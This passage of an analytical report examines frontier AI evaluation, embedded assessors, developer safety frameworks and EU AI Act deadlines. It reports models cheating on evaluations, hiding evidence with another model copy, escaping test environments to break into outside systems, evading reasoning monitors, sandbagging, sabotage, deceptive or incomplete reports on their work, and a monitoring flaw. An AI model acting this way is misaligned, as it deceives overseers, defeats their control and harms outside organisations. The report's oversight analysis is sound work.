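The formula can also be too pessimistic because it assumes that evaluators pick situations at random. A skilled team looks where it expects trouble and may find a rare failure in a few dozen attempts. But working out where to look takes preparation, which is the first thing teams cut when time is short.

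### What more time would not fix

A developer can change a model after the evaluators have finished. GPT-4 is an example, despite six months of testing before its release. The outside team that later became METR tested GPT-4 for dangerous autonomous abilities, but did not have the final version. The team said it would need to test that version before reaching a reliable judgement. A longer testing period can make the problem worse, because a model may change substantially over 20 business days.

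Developers seem to have improved on this point. OpenAI told the Financial Times that the checkpoints (versions saved partway through development) it gave testers were nearly identical to the final models. In response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI also said that o3's assessors had received both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch. METR had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

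Confidentiality terms also limit independent evaluation. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under an NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR's informal understanding was that OpenAI would check only for trade secrets, and METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had worked under similar terms when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

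The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation also ran into trouble with the measurement itself. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. During the tests GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts:

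| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Seven months earlier, its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours and 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. More time might have let METR repair the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited, but METR would still have lacked long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote later, in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

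METR still concluded, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on the developer's own numbers, which an independent evaluation is supposed to check.

OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found this somewhat reassuring, since a company that notices such behaviour would probably also notice something worse. But if a future model shows fewer faults, it may have become safer, or it may have learned to avoid detection. A tester working through an API would see the same results in both cases. METR wrote that a traditional evaluation before deployment cannot determine which is true, because that requires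 deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Reports that arrive late or not at all

Some evaluations reach the public after the model does. OpenAI launched the text version of GPT-4o in May 2024 and brought in METR and Apollo Research afterwards. METR's report followed in August. METR's report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in October 2024, four months after the model. METR has been faster since then, at least with OpenAI. Its reports on GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max all appeared on the day of release, as did its September 2026 report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

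METR's list of model reports has no entry for any of Google's Gemini models or for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, though outsiders may still have tested them. Google was one of four developers that gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a broader exercise, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Developers' own reports can also be late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. The card followed about three weeks later, and critics said it lacked detail. Google explained that it considered the first release experimental. The label made little practical difference to people already using the model, and it shows how a developer can postpone a report by calling a release experimental.

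The clearest case of late evaluation in 2026 is METR's review of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic published the report in February, and it covered, among other things, the danger of AI automating AI research. METR (2026) published its review on 8 May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the question wording and the general difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys.

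Something similar happened with Anthropic's next report, in August. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this possibility almost four months after 15 July. The reviews missed no deadline, because Anthropic issues these reports periodically and does not tie them to a launch, but an early warning is of limited use after four months.

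### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessment is meant to deal with several of these problems. Evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of an employee doing the same kind of work. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Because the evaluators stay, their work doesn't have to fit into the weeks before a launch, and they can examine models that only the developer's staff use.

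METR ran the first pilot in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. The staff member found, among other flaws, that changing one setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, so that much of it was likely to escape monitoring. METR considered this flaw very hard to discover without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. More weeks of API access would probably not have revealed it.

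The second pilot followed an emergency in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Researchers from METR and Redwood then worked at OpenAI for six days, though Mother Jones reports that OpenAI had at first allowed only two. The researchers could not query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

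In September Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did. Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Later that month OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of them gives the developer time to fix problems before publication. The delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that users need to decide whether to keep using a model.

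In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA. They were not given access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risk, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them in public. These terms are better than those METR had for a lighter review published the same month. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed that review entirely, although it made no redactions.

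Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, raises a different concern because Anthropic pays for the work and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from a group of evaluators who argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

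A separate METR project showed that evaluators with good access can learn a lot, but that little of it may reach the public. From 12 August to 29 October, METR used scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

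Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details would show other developers how to go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a serious reason, and the redactions did not hide the main finding. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself says can be interpreted in more than one way.

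OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings.

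Critics replied that this was not employee-like access. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, and Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Korbak may have a grievance, and the parent organisation of Mother Jones, another critic, has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions are not in dispute. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors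 but agreed with Korbak about the promise.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a way to take serious concerns to the company's board. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to this than anything at OpenAI, where at least two of the four assessments have fixed lengths. Apollo will stay for four months. Transluce wrote on 13 November, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that it had agreed to six weeks on site, so its pilot could not finish before the last week of December. Neither company's published terms let an evaluator delay a release.

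## Safety requirements that developers set and revised

Outside evaluators cannot delay a release, so at most companies the only rules that can delay one are in the developer's own safety framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the frameworks of twelve companies share several parts, including capability thresholds, safeguards on deployment, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to copy it).

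### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governed some of the most contested releases of 2026. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model can do. OpenAI uses two for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target by itself. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can devise and execute new kinds of attack given only a goal.

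OpenAI staff choose in advance which scores would count as a warning, then test the model, mostly with automated tests. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper work, such as tests by human experts. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches the Critical threshold needs them during development too. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight.

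An approaching launch date can weaken each of these parts. The thresholds use words such as "many" and "reasonably", so staff can judge a borderline model to be below them. OpenAI says that even a full round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a rushed test tends to understate the model's abilities and favour release. The framework sets no numerical standard for "sufficiently minimize", and OpenAI expects most new models to need few safeguards beyond those it already has. The executives who can overrule the advisory group are also responsible for the company's revenue.

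### How much the frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI measured how much these documents commit companies to. In December 2025 they scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, cover how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. The researchers supported each of the 780 scores with reasons and quotations from the framework.

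Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%.

The low scores are unsurprising because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of experience. The scores also depend on judgement, and they measure whether a commitment appears in the document, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. A more informative figure is 54%, which a company would score if it adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion. A competitor has already made each of those commitments, so a company can hardly call them impossible.

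The most important finding for early release is that most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development. Outsiders therefore cannot predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word. Vague wording can also protect companies legally, because California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, and a loose promise is harder to violate. OpenAI has since published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit Californian and European law, while the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its own decisions.

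### What happens when a rival goes first

OpenAI's April 2025 revision added a clause allowing it to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

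OpenAI's reason is that a rival's careless release raises the danger for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own precautions can achieve. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 80. OpenAI could drop to 85 and still be more protective than the rival, although 15 attempts in 100 would succeed on its model instead of one. The overall risk would hardly change if the attackers would otherwise have used the rival's model, but it would rise if some of them could only get OpenAI's. OpenAI would have to judge which is the case without being able to observe the attackers.

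Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI wrote its "more protective" condition to prevent this. But if every company had the same clause, each could lower its standards to just above the weakest company's.

TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, which relays reporting by Fortune, describes three other complaints from critics of the revision. The earlier policy barred the release of any model above "medium" risk, whereas the new one permits the release of models rated High if they have safeguards. This change is smaller than it sounds, because under the old rule models were scored with their safeguards already in place. OpenAI also stopped testing for persuasion before release and now relies on usage rules and monitoring afterwards.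 Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought this was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive, but an unnamed safety researcher found it reasonable because persuasion is hard to assess before release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the company had quietly dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models.

OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated tests that could keep up. The reason is practical, but it means that the pace of releases helped determine how OpenAI tests its models.

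Anthropic went further by weakening its commitment to pause. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training or delay deployment whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic relies instead on published safety roadmaps and on risk reports like those METR reviewed.

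Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Chris Painter of METR answered in Time magazine that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raises alarm.

The two companies wrote their clauses in response to the same pressure, but the clauses work differently. OpenAI's depends on something a rival has done in public, and OpenAI has to announce when it uses the clause. Anthropic's depends on the size of its lead, which is hard to judge because rivals keep their best models private for a time. When several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so none would have to pause under Anthropic's rule. Anthropic did postpone a large training run in November 2026, so it can still slow down without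 the pledge, but nobody could have predicted the delay from its policy.

### Three launches before 2026

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that the test had used an unreleased version of GPT-4 without approval from the joint safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI had set up for such decisions. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that some users had received results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had approved the test only afterwards. The board had formal authority to forbid a test, but Microsoft ran the search engine and evidently could start one without its approval.

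OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed safety testing into about a week to meet the launch date, and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its staff. The Wall Street Journal later reported that an analysis done after the launch found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's full assessment, published in August, rated persuasion at the lower edge of "medium", which its safety framework allowed at the time. The accounts agree that the testing was hurried but differ on whether more time would have changed the decision. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025.

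In April 2025, ten days after publishing the revised framework, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the update had done well in automated tests and that users in a small trial had preferred it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update because trial users had responded well. It began to reverse the update three days after the rollout finished.

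OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because it still had the previous version and few people had come to rely on the new one. More people relied on GPT-4o when the company later retired it altogether. The Preparedness Framework would not have stopped the update because it does not cover flattery. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat such problems as a reason to block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

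### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

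For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development", not just slow it, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI seems to have reasoned that once it had specified the controls, it could continue work that met them. This reading is defensible because the rule sets no minimum length for a halt. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it was still only promising to do so. OpenAI was therefore working out its standard for Critical models when it already had a model that might be Critical.

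OpenAI made the designation official on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did well on this test too, and in the process discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

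OpenAI concluded at the same time that its safeguards made Astra fit for release. It had considered two ways the model could lead to severe harm. A malicious user could get it to help with an attack, or it could attack something without authorisation.

- Against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On a set of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers watch for requests that get past the model, and accounts that look risky meet stricter refusals.
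- Against unauthorised action, OpenAI trained Astra to respect restrictions and added monitors that read its reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In simulated tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none.
- OpenAI also limited access. Only a small group of testers could use Astra's advanced cyber capabilities at first, and OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

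OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. That day's *Safety overview* by OpenAI (2026) disclosed an important weakness in monitoring, which OpenAI was relying on as a second layer of defence. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could underperform on tests and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected.

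An outside result also raised doubts about the first layer. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gave the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the figures do not describe the product that customers use. But OpenAI's own comparison also ran without those safeguards and favoured Astra, so a perfect score in one kind of simulation evidently did not predict the result in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated the day of the release, includes a section on the institute's alignment tests, so the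 company had at least some of the institute's results when it released the model.

### Work that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's first training pause of 2026 followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. Several others came after it.

| What OpenAI held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
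| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Until each piece of work met them |
| Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, after an incident on 20 September | 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Withheld on 28 September |

OpenAI acknowledged that these measures delay its research, and it estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

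The September incident shows that OpenAI's practice lagged behind its new rules. In August the company had announced that, after a top-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 20 September a model in training found a way around a network block and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. If the alert was top priority, staff missed the 30-minute deadline by a wide margin. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company has since built a control that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. This reduces the technical delay, but people still have to decide to give the order.

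The clearest case of a developer keeping to a safety requirement is OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily on difficult tasks, but a model that keeps going is also more likely to exceed a limit. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor, according to LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns*.

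Unlike a pause in training, OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout kept a planned product from customers. But OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and it announced the decision the day before a White House meeting on AI, when restraint was good publicity. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quoted academics who welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared it to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone debated it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight because outsiders could not see how OpenAI had decided.

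OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, described the process more fully. A model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another to move from internal to external deployment. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Both add to the 2025 framework, but the document keeps the earlier discretionary language, saying that decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

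### What cleared GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, seven weeks after the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes its main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI also found that some attempts to trick the new models worked better than before, and it adjusted the models' refusals in response.

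GPT-6.2 Astra was cleared mainly on its similarity to a model already on sale, along with what OpenAI called its strongest safeguards yet. This standard is reasonable if the older model has done little harm in use. It is less reassuring about inaccurate reporting to users, which contributed to the failure of GPT-6.1 Astra, because GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than the model on sale in part of this area. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time.

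GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public release to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which the 2025 framework defines as giving every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At that threshold, the framework specifically requires security controls such as protection against theft. OpenAI added monitoring and alignment checks. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for admitting the result but doubted that the measures would be enough when they mattered most.

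### Models at work inside the company

Most of these requirements apply before a developer releases a model to customers, but employees use the models too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported at launch that many of the company's employees used GPT-6.2 Sol as their default model. The 2025 framework covers some internal use. It requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before OpenAI deploys a model with High cyber capability internally on a large scale, but it requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. Staff may also train a model, test it and give it real work in the same period, which blurs the line between development and use.

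Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI criticised this arrangement at a briefing reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). Chan said models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and often ran without the usual safeguards. He thought this might have contributed to recent incidents but did not name one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that models which broke into other organisations' systems were running without some of the protections on their public versions.

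Good testing partly requires versions of a model that almost never refuse, and OpenAI's framework calls for them. The mistake was to run them where they could reach the outside world. OpenAI admitted in August that its monitoring had concentrated on what it considered the riskiest internal work and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It now requires a model to pass an alignment check before staff use it, and it monitors all internal deployments that involve tools. Outsiders have few ways to check how well this works. In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety, according to ITPro. No court has yet ruled on those claims.

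Stricter requirements for release can increase risky internal use. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (*AI employees sound alarm*, 2026) that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some people in the debates proposed keeping future models for internal use, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot examine the models, but the fears are consistent with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

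OpenAI's spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow the pace of releases, but did not address use inside the company. On that point, Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." IT之家 reports that OpenAI employees can give an internally deployed model wider access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its code. The 2025 framework includes a promise to publish information about test results for "major deployments", so a model used only inside the company could do a great deal of work before the public learns what the tests found.

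## Releases that precede laws and official review

A law can require what a developer's own framework only promises. But legislators usually give companies time to prepare, and developers keep releasing models in the meantime. Whether a release came "before the law" depends on which of four dates one has in mind:

- when legislators pass the law
- when companies must start complying with it
- when an authority can investigate and fine companies that don't comply
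- when products that were already on sale must comply.

If a developer releases a model after its legal duties begin but before enforcement starts, those duties still apply. However, no authority can yet punish the developer for ignoring them.

### The AI Act's timetable

The EU's AI Act regulates models and finished products separately. The provider of a general-purpose model has duties whatever people use the model for. Other rules cover high-risk systems, which include AI products with a sensitive purpose, such as ranking job applicants, and AI safety components in regulated products, such as some medical devices. If a software company builds a hiring tool on GPT-5, OpenAI has the duties for the model and the software company has those for the tool.

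| | General-purpose models | High-risk uses, such as hiring | High-risk AI in regulated products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators adopt the act | 13 June 2024 | 13 June 2024 | 13 June 2024 |
| Duties apply | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Enforcement starts | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older products must comply | 2 August 2027 | Only after a significant design change | Only after a significant design change |

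The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the act, set the dates for high-risk systems. Under the act's original text, the duties for uses such as hiring would have begun on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The European Union published the final version of the amending regulation on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

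The EU kept the original dates for its rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2025 every provider has had to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The basic duties also apply to models far below the frontier. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) reports that the Commission's threshold is more than 10^23 training operations for a model that can generate language, a thousandth of California's figure.

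For the first year the European Commission could not enforce these duties. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May 2026 that it was still relying on developers to volunteer access. OpenAI had offered to let it examine GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, but the talks had not reached the question of access. Anthropic had given the model to selected technology and security companies before the Commission could examine it, although the UK AI Security Institute had tested it.

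Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office can also bar a company from the EU market and was hiring 38 more people for the work. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

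The duty to publish a summary was then almost 13 months old, so these companies are the best available evidence of what happened while the duties were unenforced. A request for information does not establish that a company broke the law, and some of the companies may offer only models from before August 2025, which have another year to comply.

In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had attacked other organisations. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers models on the market but not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. A court may have to decide whether the act covers such cases.

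The European Commission may open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, though perhaps not before January 2027, according to *EU will offenbar formelle Untersuchungen gegen OpenAI und Anthropic einleiten*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was studying the replies. Each company could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

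### What a sale before the deadline is worth

Article 111 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. A developer that released a model on 1 August 2025 therefore had two more years to comply than one that released it a day later.

Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* applies the rule to modified models, such as those another company has trained further. If the original and the modified version both came out before the deadline, both have until 2027 to comply. If both came out after it, neither gets extra time. An old model that somebody modifies after the deadline is a harder case, because treating the new version as old would let companies extend the exemption.

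There is no good evidence that any developer timed a frontier release to gain those two years. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, both less than a week too late to qualify. Perhaps neither model was ready earlier. The benefit would also have been small, since both companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice and a frontier model is usually out of date within two years.

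The rule for high-risk systems gives a larger reward for early release. Under the amended Article 111, the act applies to a system released before the act's duties take effect only if the system's design later changes significantly. According to the introduction to the Omnibus, a company that has lawfully sold even one unit before the deadline can keep selling others of the same type and model without new certification. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, interprets the rule the same way.

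If a software company sells the first copy of its hiring tool on 1 December 2027, it could still sell identical copies in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements. If it makes the first sale a day later, every copy has to meet them. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever the date of the first sale.

The exemption in Article 111 gives companies a reason to sell early and then leave the design alone, even if a change would make the product safer. It is unclear how much this matters for tools built on frontier models. Developers replace those models every few months, and Article 111 does not specify whether putting a new model inside an old hiring tool is a significant change to the tool's design. If it is, few such tools will keep the exemption for long.

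The Omnibus also made the exemption available to more products. Originally, a high-risk system had to be first sold before 2 August 2026 to qualify. The amended text moves that deadline to the date when the duties begin, which gives companies 16 more months for hiring tools and two more years for AI in regulated products. The postponement will therefore have effects well beyond the new dates, for as long as companies keep selling products they first sold in the extra months. Nobody yet knows whether companies will rush products out to qualify, since both deadlines are still ahead.

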